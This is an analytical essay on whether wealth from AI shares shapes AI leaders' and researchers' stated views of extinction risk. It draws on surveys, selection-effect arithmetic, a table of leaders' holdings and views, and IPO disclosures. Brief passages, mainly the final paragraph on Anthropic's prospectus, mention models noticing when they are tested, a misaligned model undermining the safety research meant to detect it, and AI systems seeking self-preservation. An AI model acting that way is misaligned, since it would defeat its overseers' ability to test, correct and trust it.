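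About 30 per cent of the Cybernews respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The results include no comparison by employer, and a sample of 103 could hardly support one. If 20 respondents worked for companies, each would account for five percentage points of the industry figure.

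Two other recent surveys mixed people from different sectors, but the accounts of them cited here don't separate the answers by employer. The Decoder reports that 67 per cent of the 475 respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were academics. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of a catastrophe included losses of $100 billion, so someone could expect several catastrophes and still have a p(doom) near zero.

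Older surveys show that AI researchers were already concerned about risk before the present fortunes were made. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, and 68 per cent thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority. Portfolio reports a similar figure for December 2024, when 72 per cent wanted more safety research. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

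In the NLP survey, academics were more likely than people in industry to say that private firms had too much influence over the field. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American AI experts, those at universities were less confident than those at private companies that companies would develop AI responsibly. So where researchers work may affect how much they trust companies, even if it has little effect on how dangerous they think AI is. It is equally possible that researchers who distrust companies prefer to stay at universities.

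Even a survey that separated respondents by type of employer would show little about who holds equity. "Industry" includes a bank's data analyst with no shares, a start-up engineer whose shares may never be worth anything, and a wealthy early employee of OpenAI. A university professor may also own AI shares or consult for an AI company. Researchers would have to ask about shares directly, but they could ask for a range, since few people would tell a stranger exactly what their holdings are worth.

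### How selection can hide or create a difference

Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. Companies offer jobs to all 1,000, and 10 per cent of the worried researchers and 30 per cent of the others accept. The companies now employ 30 worried people and 210 others, so 12.5 per cent of their staff are worried. Outside the companies, 270 worried people and 490 others remain, so 35.5 per cent are worried. Outsiders are almost three times as likely to be worried as company staff, although no one has changed their mind.

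If the companies appeal to worried people instead, perhaps by promising to put safety first, the result is reversed. If 40 per cent of the worried researchers and 20 per cent of the others accept job offers, 46 per cent of the staff are worried, compared with 24 per cent of outsiders. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that working at an AI company makes people more aware of the danger, and would be just as wrong.

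Both kinds of company can also exist at once. Suppose Company A recruits in the first way and Company B in the second:

| | Worried | Not worried | Proportion worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| Company B | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| Everyone else | 150 | 350 | 30% |

Together, the two companies employ 150 worried people and 350 others, so 30 per cent of people in industry are worried, the same as outside it. A survey that recorded only whether people worked in industry or academia would show no difference. This could explain the similarity that Karanam reports between the sectors. Anthropic and Nvidia may well attract very different people, and grouping their staff together would conceal that.

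Selection can even reverse the apparent effect of money. Suppose Company B is the only company, and it hires 120 worried researchers and 140 others. The employees' shares then become so valuable that 40 of the 120 stop worrying. This leaves 80 of the 260 staff worried, or 31 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of outsiders. The staff still look more worried than outsiders, even though their shares have reduced worry among them. The absence of a gap between industry and academia is therefore weak evidence against motivated reasoning, and a large gap would be weak evidence for it.

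Differences in who chooses to reply can also distort a survey's results, and even modest ones can matter when about nine in ten people ignore the invitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an extreme example. People at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, and their median estimate before the event began was about 50 per cent. They were not AI researchers, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey, but much of the gap probably arose because people who come to an event about extinction are already thinking about it. Company staff may have a further reason not to reply if they fear that their employer would object.

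### Knowing the arguments

Field thought many sceptics might not know the arguments for taking AI risk seriously. He asked people how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

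This difference is large, but the overall relationship is weaker than it suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Other people may have learned the terms after becoming worried.

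Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that explaining the arguments would change many minds. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts. Three warned of technological dangers, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. There was a slight trend towards more concern afterwards, but no clear effect, and even strongly contrasting texts produced similar responses. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so each text had about 20 readers, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Reading a few pages is also very different from years of familiarity.

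The most prominent people in the debate have argued with one another in public for years, so ignorance of the opposing arguments cannot explain their disagreement. Yann LeCun, for example, knows the case for instrumental convergence and rejects it. Among ordinary engineers, familiarity with the arguments could still matter, and owning shares could increase or reduce it. An engineer may avoid reading about something that threatens her savings, or she may read more about it, like the Israeli voters who began to follow financial news once they had some shares.

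### Different forecasts and causal assumptions

Another approach is to look for exactly where two people's arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview series mostly about science and technology. They divided each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true.

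LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what current AI systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves. LeCun also thinks that many good AI systems could keep a bad one in check, but Yampolskiy says there is no second chance after extinction. If they agreed about how quickly AI will advance, several of their other disagreements would disappear.

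The researchers called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on any other. Across 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, they compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise people used.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
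| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts caused disagreement more than twice as often as expected from how often people made them, while current facts caused it only half as often as expected. So optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree mostly about what will happen and what would cause it. Koçak and colleagues say an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views worked through their disagreements over several months, reached much the same conclusion.

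This explanation is compatible with the interest explanation. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their premises, and they analysed public statements, which may differ from private beliefs. Since wishful thinking is stronger when evidence is ambiguous, money might well influence the forecasts on which the two sides disagree.

The results are stronger evidence against the idea that optimists simply care less about human survival. But podcast guests are unlikely to say they would risk everyone's life for money, so the method would probably miss anyone who would. Hinton's charge against Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman concerns this kind of unspoken value.

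The UCL survey provides separate evidence that forecasts matter. In it, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. This difference is much clearer than any the survey found between companies and universities on existential risk.

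People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Overall, though, only 29 per cent of researchers wanted this and four in ten did not (Tech Brew, 2025). Dario Amodei, who is both optimistic about AI and alarmed by it, may therefore be less unusual than he seems.

Researchers at the leading companies may expect rapid progress more often than academics do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers about whether AI could soon improve itself faster and faster. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Expectations of explosive growth support the value of company researchers' shares, but such growth is also what many people fear most, so expecting it would tend to make these researchers more alarmed as well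 as more bullish. They may also have seen more of what unreleased models can do. The sample is too small to rule out any of these explanations.

### Distance from the technology

While studying the accuracy of nuclear missiles, Donald MacKenzie proposed that people's certainty about a technology depends on how close they are to it. The engineers who produced the evidence were fairly uncertain because they knew how many assumptions and awkward test results lay behind it. Opponents of the missiles, or supporters of rival weapons, were uncertain because they distrusted the whole enterprise. The most certain people were in between. They were committed to the technology and relied on what the engineers told them, but had not done the work themselves. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, they form a dip, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

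In AI, the people who train and test models would be on the near side of the trough, and many outside critics would be on the far side. Investors, sales staff, and executives who do no research would be at the bottom. Jensen Huang fits this description quite well. His company makes the chips on which others build AI models, and he puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. But MacKenzie's idea predicts only how certain people are, not whether they are optimists or pessimists. A campaigner who accepted the case for extinction from researchers she trusts, and now thinks it almost certain, would also be in the trough.

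O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the related idea that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, but their paper doesn't show this. They asked people how much of their job involved AI, and 75 per cent answered "mostly" and 20 per cent "somewhat", but they report no comparison of how certain the two groups were. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in which 41 per cent of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Someone can be sure that a technology is both very useful and very dangerous, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the scientists were more uncertain.

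The certainty trough matters for the interest explanation because executives and investors tend to own the most shares and do the least technical work. If they are unusually confident, either their financial stake or their distance from the technical work could be the reason. A fair test would compare engineers and sales staff who joined the same company at the same time and received equally valuable shares. The engineers should be about as confident as the sales staff if money explains the sales staff's confidence, but less sure if distance explains it, whether they think the danger is large or small.

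## AI leaders' holdings compared with their stated views

The surveys of AI researchers probably missed most of the people who have become very rich from AI. Some of their holdings are public, because publicly traded companies have to disclose what their leaders own and because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put its founders' private papers before a jury. We don't have their private estimates of AI risk, so we can compare their holdings only with their public statements.

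The table covers ten of the most prominent people in the dispute. The Anthropic holdings come from the company's amended prospectus, as listed by founder in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They are valued at about $85 a share, the price that *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave the day after trading began. Sam Altman's position comes from *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). Forbes's estimate of Jensen Huang's wealth is taken from *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (Nairametrics, 2026).

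Few of the ten leaders have answered the same question about extinction. The nearest equivalent is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Signed" in the table refers to that statement.

| Person | Economic stake | Stated view of the danger | View before the stake |
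|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 237 million Anthropic shares, about $20 billion (November 2026) | Signed; put the chance of things going very badly at 25% (2025) | Co-wrote a paper on AI accidents while at Google (2016) |
| Jack Clark | 239 million Anthropic shares, about $20 billion (November 2026) | Called himself both optimistic and deeply afraid (2025) | Co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI while at OpenAI (2018) |
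| Sam Altman | No direct equity in OpenAI (October 2026) | Signed | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (February 2015) |
| Elon Musk | Founder's stake in xAI, now part of SpaceX (2026) | Put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10–20% (2024) | Called AI probably our biggest existential threat (2014) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% of Meta (2025) | Called doomsday warnings irresponsible (2017) | Has owned the shares since 2004 |
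| Jensen Huang | Fortune of $154 billion, mostly from Nvidia (9 November 2026) | Gave a zero chance of the world ending by 2030 (2026) | Co-founded Nvidia in 1993, long before it depended on AI |
| Demis Hassabis | Sold DeepMind to Google in 2014; present holding undisclosed | Signed | Little on record from before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 |
| Yann LeCun | Founder's stake in AMI Labs, after leaving Meta (late 2025) | Dismisses the danger of extinction | Dismissed it while at Meta |
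| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023; any remaining shares undisclosed | Signed; 10–20% chance of catastrophic harm | Until shortly before he left, thought such systems were decades away |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor; co-founded Element AI, which another company bought in 2020 | Signed | Began to warn of extinction in 2023 |

### Similar stakes, different views

Musk and Zuckerberg each own a large part of a company that builds advanced AI models, and both were billionaires long before those models existed. In 2017, Zuckerberg called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg made his remark more than five years before Meta first let anyone download one of these models. This weakens the objection that he had more to fear from regulation because strict rules could have ended such releases.

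Hinton and LeCun are a closer match. Both helped to invent modern neural networks, and both joined a large technology company in 2013 while keeping a university post and stayed for about a decade or longer. Hinton came to fear that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun did not. Working for a technology company can't explain that disagreement, though their shareholdings may have been very different.

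Anthropic's seven co-founders have the most closely matched holdings of any group. Just before the company went public, they each held between 240.6 and 244.2 million shares, a difference of 1.5 per cent between the smallest holding and the largest. If one founder privately thinks extinction is much more likely than another does, the size of their holdings can't explain the difference. Owning shares could still help explain a belief all seven share, such as that the world is safer with Anthropic in it.

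### Different stakes, similar views

Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. At the time, Altman ran OpenAI without owning shares in it, Amodei was a founder of Anthropic with a large holding, Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio was a professor. Their agreement counts against the idea that a person's stake decides which side he takes. But the statement is a crude measure, because someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50. Even if Amodei's shares had lowered his estimate from, say, 40 per cent to 25, he would still have signed.

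Comparing two leaders within OpenAI holds more constant. Greg Brockman, its president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Altman has only a salary of about $76,000 and what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver" of equity through an old investment in Y Combinator, a backer of start-ups. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Brockman, appearing with Altman at a conference, said he had urged Altman to take equity and that this was one of the few points on which they disagreed. If Brockman's stake had greatly changed how he saw the company's dangers, we would expect the two to disagree about more. This is weak evidence, since executives have good reason to play down their disagreements in public. The two men's finances are also linked, because in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share, then worth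 $10 million, of the office that manages Altman's private investments.

Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI hasn't convinced people that he is disinterested. He told Vanity Fair that he regretted taking none, calling the decision a "big trust-destroying thing". Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that would be closer to the truth, and that he wanted interesting, important work and to leave a mark. He also has money in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed working with OpenAI. In September 2026 he put off OpenAI's listing on safety grounds, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. The delay cost him much less than it might have cost Brockman, so it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the same decision by a large shareholder would be.

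### When the stake changed

Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI before he resigned from Google, so his departure doesn't explain the change. Bengio changed his mind in the same few months, after the release of ChatGPT, while his job and shareholdings stayed the same. The new models are the most likely cause in both cases. Leaving Google probably affected what Hinton said in public more than what he believed.

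LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn how the physical world works instead of mainly predicting text. He dismissed the danger of extinction before he left and has continued to since. His opinion that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence now suits his business, which offers an alternative. But he published a plan for that alternative in 2022, while Meta was paying him, so in his case the belief led to the stake, although he now has more to lose financially by changing his mind.

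Musk was alarmed about AI before he had much money in it. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, recounts that he gave OpenAI about $38 million and left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. His risk estimate didn't noticeably fall afterwards, but he began to argue that a maximally curious AI, of the kind xAI intended to build, would be safer than the others. This is roughly what we would expect if Lukács was right that ownership affects beliefs about remedies more than beliefs about dangers.

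Amodei's estimates of AI risk also did not fall as his wealth grew. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at between 10 and 25 per cent, and in September 2025 he put it at 25. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), investors by then valued Anthropic at $183 billion, many times its value two years earlier. This suggests that growing wealth was not making him calmer, but he may have learned something alarming in those two years that would have raised his estimate further if he had no stake in the company. A critic who thinks alarm is good for Anthropic would also have predicted a high estimate throughout.

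The most useful change of this kind is Huang's resignation from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, because it freed him from speaking for the company without taking away his shares. He resigned after his board began an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Unlike Hinton, he did not leave because his views on AI had changed. If he dismissed the danger because of his job, he should start to sound less certain, but if he did so because of his shares, he should sound the same until he sells them. The test is complicated by a fall of more than 14 per cent in Nvidia's share price early that day, which would have cost him roughly $20 billion if nearly all his fortune was in Nvidia.

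Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading and fell to $85 the next afternoon, amid a general decline in technology shares, so each founder lost nearly $3 billion on paper. Such a loss could reveal motivated reasoning, but only if researchers had the founders' private estimates of extinction risk from before and after it. This loss was probably too small to change anyone's estimate, since it was an eighth of a fortune that had no market price a week earlier.

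### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give 80 per cent of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. Amodei set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it in its registration statement in October. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. At $85 a share, each founder would give away about $16 billion.

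A founder who fulfils the pledge to give away four-fifths of the $20 billion shown in the table would still have $4 billion. Most people would find that almost as comfortable as $20 billion, so the pledge removes little of whatever reason he has to protect his own way of life. He could also keep his part in the founders' joint vote even after giving away 98 per cent of his shares.

Money that a founder intends to give away can also bias him. A founder who thinks his $16 billion could save a million lives may care more about the share price than one who would spend the money on luxuries, and he can tell himself that he is not being selfish. So the founders' pledges might not make their judgement more neutral, even if they all keep them.

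Anthropic's co-founders have so far parted with only a small part of their holdings. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the public offering, or 1.4 per cent of their holding, for about $280 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Dario Amodei has also given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors can recommend grants but can't take the money back. The gift is worth about $390 million, just under 2 per cent of his total.

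The timing of later gifts could be better evidence of the founders' beliefs than the percentage. Someone who expects a high chance of extinction within ten years, and thinks money can lower it, should spend heavily on prevention now because a donation in 2040 may come too late, while someone who thinks the danger is small can wait for the shares to rise and then fund hospitals. If the founders gave quickly and mostly to AI safety, this would be a costly signal that they believe their warnings. Slow giving would be harder to interpret, because they might also sell gradually to avoid depressing the share price for everyone else.

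### Private papers from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had enriched themselves by abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case still produced evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wrote in private while deciding who should own the company. There is almost no such evidence for other AI leaders.

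In 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research. They considered giving Musk a majority interest and almost complete control of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Brockman wrote in his journal that September, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). In another line, which Tom's Hardware quotes, he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. OpenAI has acknowledged that the journal is real.

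Brockman was clearly thinking about both money and control, but we can't tell from his journal which mattered more to him. He had no OpenAI shares at the time, because the company did not create a for-profit arm until 2019. He hoped for a fortune before he owned any shares, so the journal is not an example of ownership changing someone's mind.

The clearest gap between private thought and public statement concerns OpenAI's legal form. On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that it would stay a non-profit. Brockman then wrote that they could not say they were committed to this if three months later they were doing something else. He meant that the commitment would have been a lie if they had then changed course, although The Next Web reports that he called it "a lie" outright. Even so, he worried about telling a donor something he might not mean, which is close to what critics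 suspect when AI leaders talk about risk.

Musk's conduct in those years shows how hard it can be to separate fear from ambition. Emails published by OpenAI and described in Fortune (2024) show that he supported raising billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI says he tried to make the company part of Tesla. Brockman testified that at a dinner in 2015, before they founded OpenAI, Musk asked those at the table whether Hassabis was evil. Someone who thinks the danger depends on who controls AI may sincerely conclude that he should control it himself, but a cynic could describe the same behaviour as using alarm to gain power.

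When Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, learned of Altman's financial gift to Brockman, he told Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he would not put it quite like that.

All these passages need some caution, because Musk's lawyers chose the most damaging lines from years of notes, and people write things in journals that they later reject. The passages are good evidence that money and control influenced how the founders wanted to organise OpenAI. But none of them gives a probability of disaster, and they don't show whether money or control affected how dangerous the founders thought AI was.

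### Funders, academics and critics

Mannheim's general conception of ideology requires asking the same questions about people who warn of the danger or attack the companies. Some of the largest donors to AI safety own AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded research on extinction risk for well over a decade, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists him among Anthropic's investors. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he signed the letter. A pause would have stopped Anthropic too, so his shares do not seem to have determined his politics. They might have influenced a narrower judgement, such as whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

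Family ties can also create a stake. Daniela Amodei's disclosed holding includes about 264,500 options and share units that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky. He joined Anthropic after years leading Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy disclosed the connection while he worked there, which let others allow for a possible bias but didn't remove it.

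Far more of the money for studying AI's dangers may in future depend on AI companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made grants of about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Anthropic's founders have pledged shares worth about $114 billion at $85 each. If 1 per cent of that went to safety research every year, the research would receive more than $1 billion annually. Researchers who relied on such grants would have a financial stake in AI companies even if they owned no shares. Donors who admire Anthropic could also fund people who agree with them.

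In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn and an organisation set up by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Tallinn and Schmidt have both invested in Anthropic. Bengio began warning about AI two years before he founded LawZero, so the grants can't have caused his warnings, but they may give him a reason not to soften them.

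The financial incentive a grant gives an academic depends on what else they could earn. A leading machine learning professor who takes $200,000 a year to study extinction risk, when she could get several million at an AI company, is giving up money to do so. If anything, her financial incentive is to say the risk is low. The incentive is different for someone who has no offer from a company and whose whole career is in AI safety.

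Both alarmists and sceptics sell books. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which argues that the technology is overhyped. If such a book sold 100,000 copies and earned its authors $3 a copy, they would make $300,000. Amodei's holding gains that much whenever Anthropic's share price rises by an eighth of a cent. This doesn't prove that the writer is less biased, because $300,000 may mean much more to a writer than another billion means to Amodei. A better reason to doubt that royalties explain Yudkowsky's view is that he had been warning about AI for about two decades before the book.

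Some critics own a competing company. Musk, who owns xAI, asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, which would have badly damaged one of xAI's main rivals. He could have been right, as could the doctors with ties to pioglitazone's makers who recommended it over rosiglitazone, but his criticism of a competitor is weaker evidence than his warnings about AI in general.

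### What ten cases can refute

Amodei and Musk are counterexamples to the claim that people with a large stake in AI always play down the risk of extinction. Huang and Zuckerberg are counterexamples to the claim that such people always play it up, and LeCun is a counterexample to the claim that researchers always become alarmed once they leave a technology giant. People often argue as if these claims were true, although a careful person would not defend them.

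Ten people are too few to settle the more reasonable claim, that owning shares shifts opinion somewhat, on average, in one direction. Suppose five of them had large stakes and five had small ones, and that four people in the first group were calm about AI risk and one in the second was. If someone assigned five calm and five worried opinions at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in five. The ten cases are also not fully independent. Amodei and Clark founded a company together, as did Musk and Altman, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have influenced one another for decades.

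The way people become famous creates a worse problem. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in AI, 100 are very rich, and a fifth of both the rich and the rest are alarmed about AI risk, so money makes no difference to their views. All 100 rich people are famous. Journalists prefer striking warnings, so among the other 900, 18 of the 180 alarmed people become famous, but only 7 of the 720 calm ones do.

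| | Alarmed | Calm | Proportion alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: rich | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Everyone: not rich | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Famous: rich | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Famous: not rich | 18 | 7 | 72% |

Someone who studied only famous people would conclude that wealth makes people much calmer about AI. A table of well-known names, including the one above, could therefore show a strong link between money and opinion where none exists, or hide a real one if people became famous for different reasons. To estimate the effect of wealth on views about AI, a researcher would have to choose people without regard to fame, such as everyone who held a research post at one of five AI companies in January 2020, and then compare how their views changed as some became rich and others didn't.

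## What AI companies tell investors and how they act

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics saw the warnings as advertising. Companies risk very little by making speeches, so it is more useful to look at what they tell investors, who can sue over misleading statements, and at what they do when safety costs them money.

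### Warnings before a share sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted draft paperwork for a listing, and OpenAI filed the same month. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He also thought recent break-ins by AI agents could be early signs of something worse.

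Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models that its employees have. He also wanted American regulation, voluntary coordination between companies until that regulation arrived, and an international regime that included China. None of this would seriously hurt Anthropic's business, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The article said Anthropic's models were capable enough for most of its business customers, and that a pause might even help the company if it also slowed the makers of cheaper open models.

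In *Anthropic上市*, 白 and 石 cite the American academic Cal Newport, who calls it "doomsday marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while commercialising the technology. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long accused AI companies of exaggerating what their systems can do. If he is right, warnings about superhuman AI could mislead investors in the same way as boasts about it. Marcus still favours strict regulation of the companies.

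Yann LeCun suspects a different motive, regulatory capture. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model, he told a worried American senator that people with this motive were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. David Sacks had made much the same accusation a month earlier. Their accusation concerns warnings to lawmakers, whereas Newport is complaining about what investors and the public are told. A warning might appeal to both audiences, but only if investors expect the resulting rules to hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself.

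One reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Sam Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence several months before he co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents five years before Anthropic existed. They therefore probably did not invent the fear to sell shares, though they may find it useful now. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate insincerity to judge that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but says the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

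Shapira's version of the charge is the most convincing. A company gains much more by telling customers that AI is dangerous and that the company knows how to handle it than by telling them that AI will probably kill them whatever anyone does.

Another reply is that the warnings must be bad marketing, because investors who believed them would pay less for the shares. That argument works for some dangers but not for extinction. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion if nothing went wrong. A 10 per cent chance that governments permanently halt advanced AI and make the shares worthless should lower the price to $1.8 trillion, because investors could have avoided the loss by investing elsewhere. A 10 per cent chance of extinction gives them no such reason to invest elsewhere, as Mint's *Anthropic isn't the end of man* also points out.

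So warnings of accidents that people survive could hurt a company's standing with investors much more than warnings of extinction, which may hurt it very little. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that investors' more immediate concern was how misbehaving models might affect the companies' ability to grow.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune published an interview in which Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety, and said OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also said in the interview that it was unacceptable to take something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the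 decade (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*, 2026).

If OpenAI gave up a profitable listing because of safety, that would count against the charge that talk of AI risk is marketing, but it is unclear how much it gave up. The New York Times reported in June that the company was already leaning towards listing in 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then tumbled. Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) noted another report that OpenAI could file publicly as soon as September, so the company's plans may have been unsettled.

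OpenAI also did not need to go public to raise money. In October it was seeking commitments from private investors before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Safety may have been one of Altman's reasons for the delay, but the delay is weak evidence of that because it was already likely and left the company able to raise billions.

### What Anthropic's prospectus says

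Anthropic says in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to people who may buy its shares, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters reported on a draft in late September, and Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges in the filing that this concern exists even "within our organization".

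Anthropic's IPO filing attaches conditions to its warning about catastrophic risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one passage ties the danger to people misusing, replicating or weaponising AI systems, or letting them act with a high degree of autonomy. Another passage, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), says that advanced AI could pose such risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic adds that rivals may not adopt similar safeguards and that it can't assure anyone its own efforts will succeed.

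The technical passages are more specific and in some ways more worrying. Models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to detect those goals. The company says it may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match its own.

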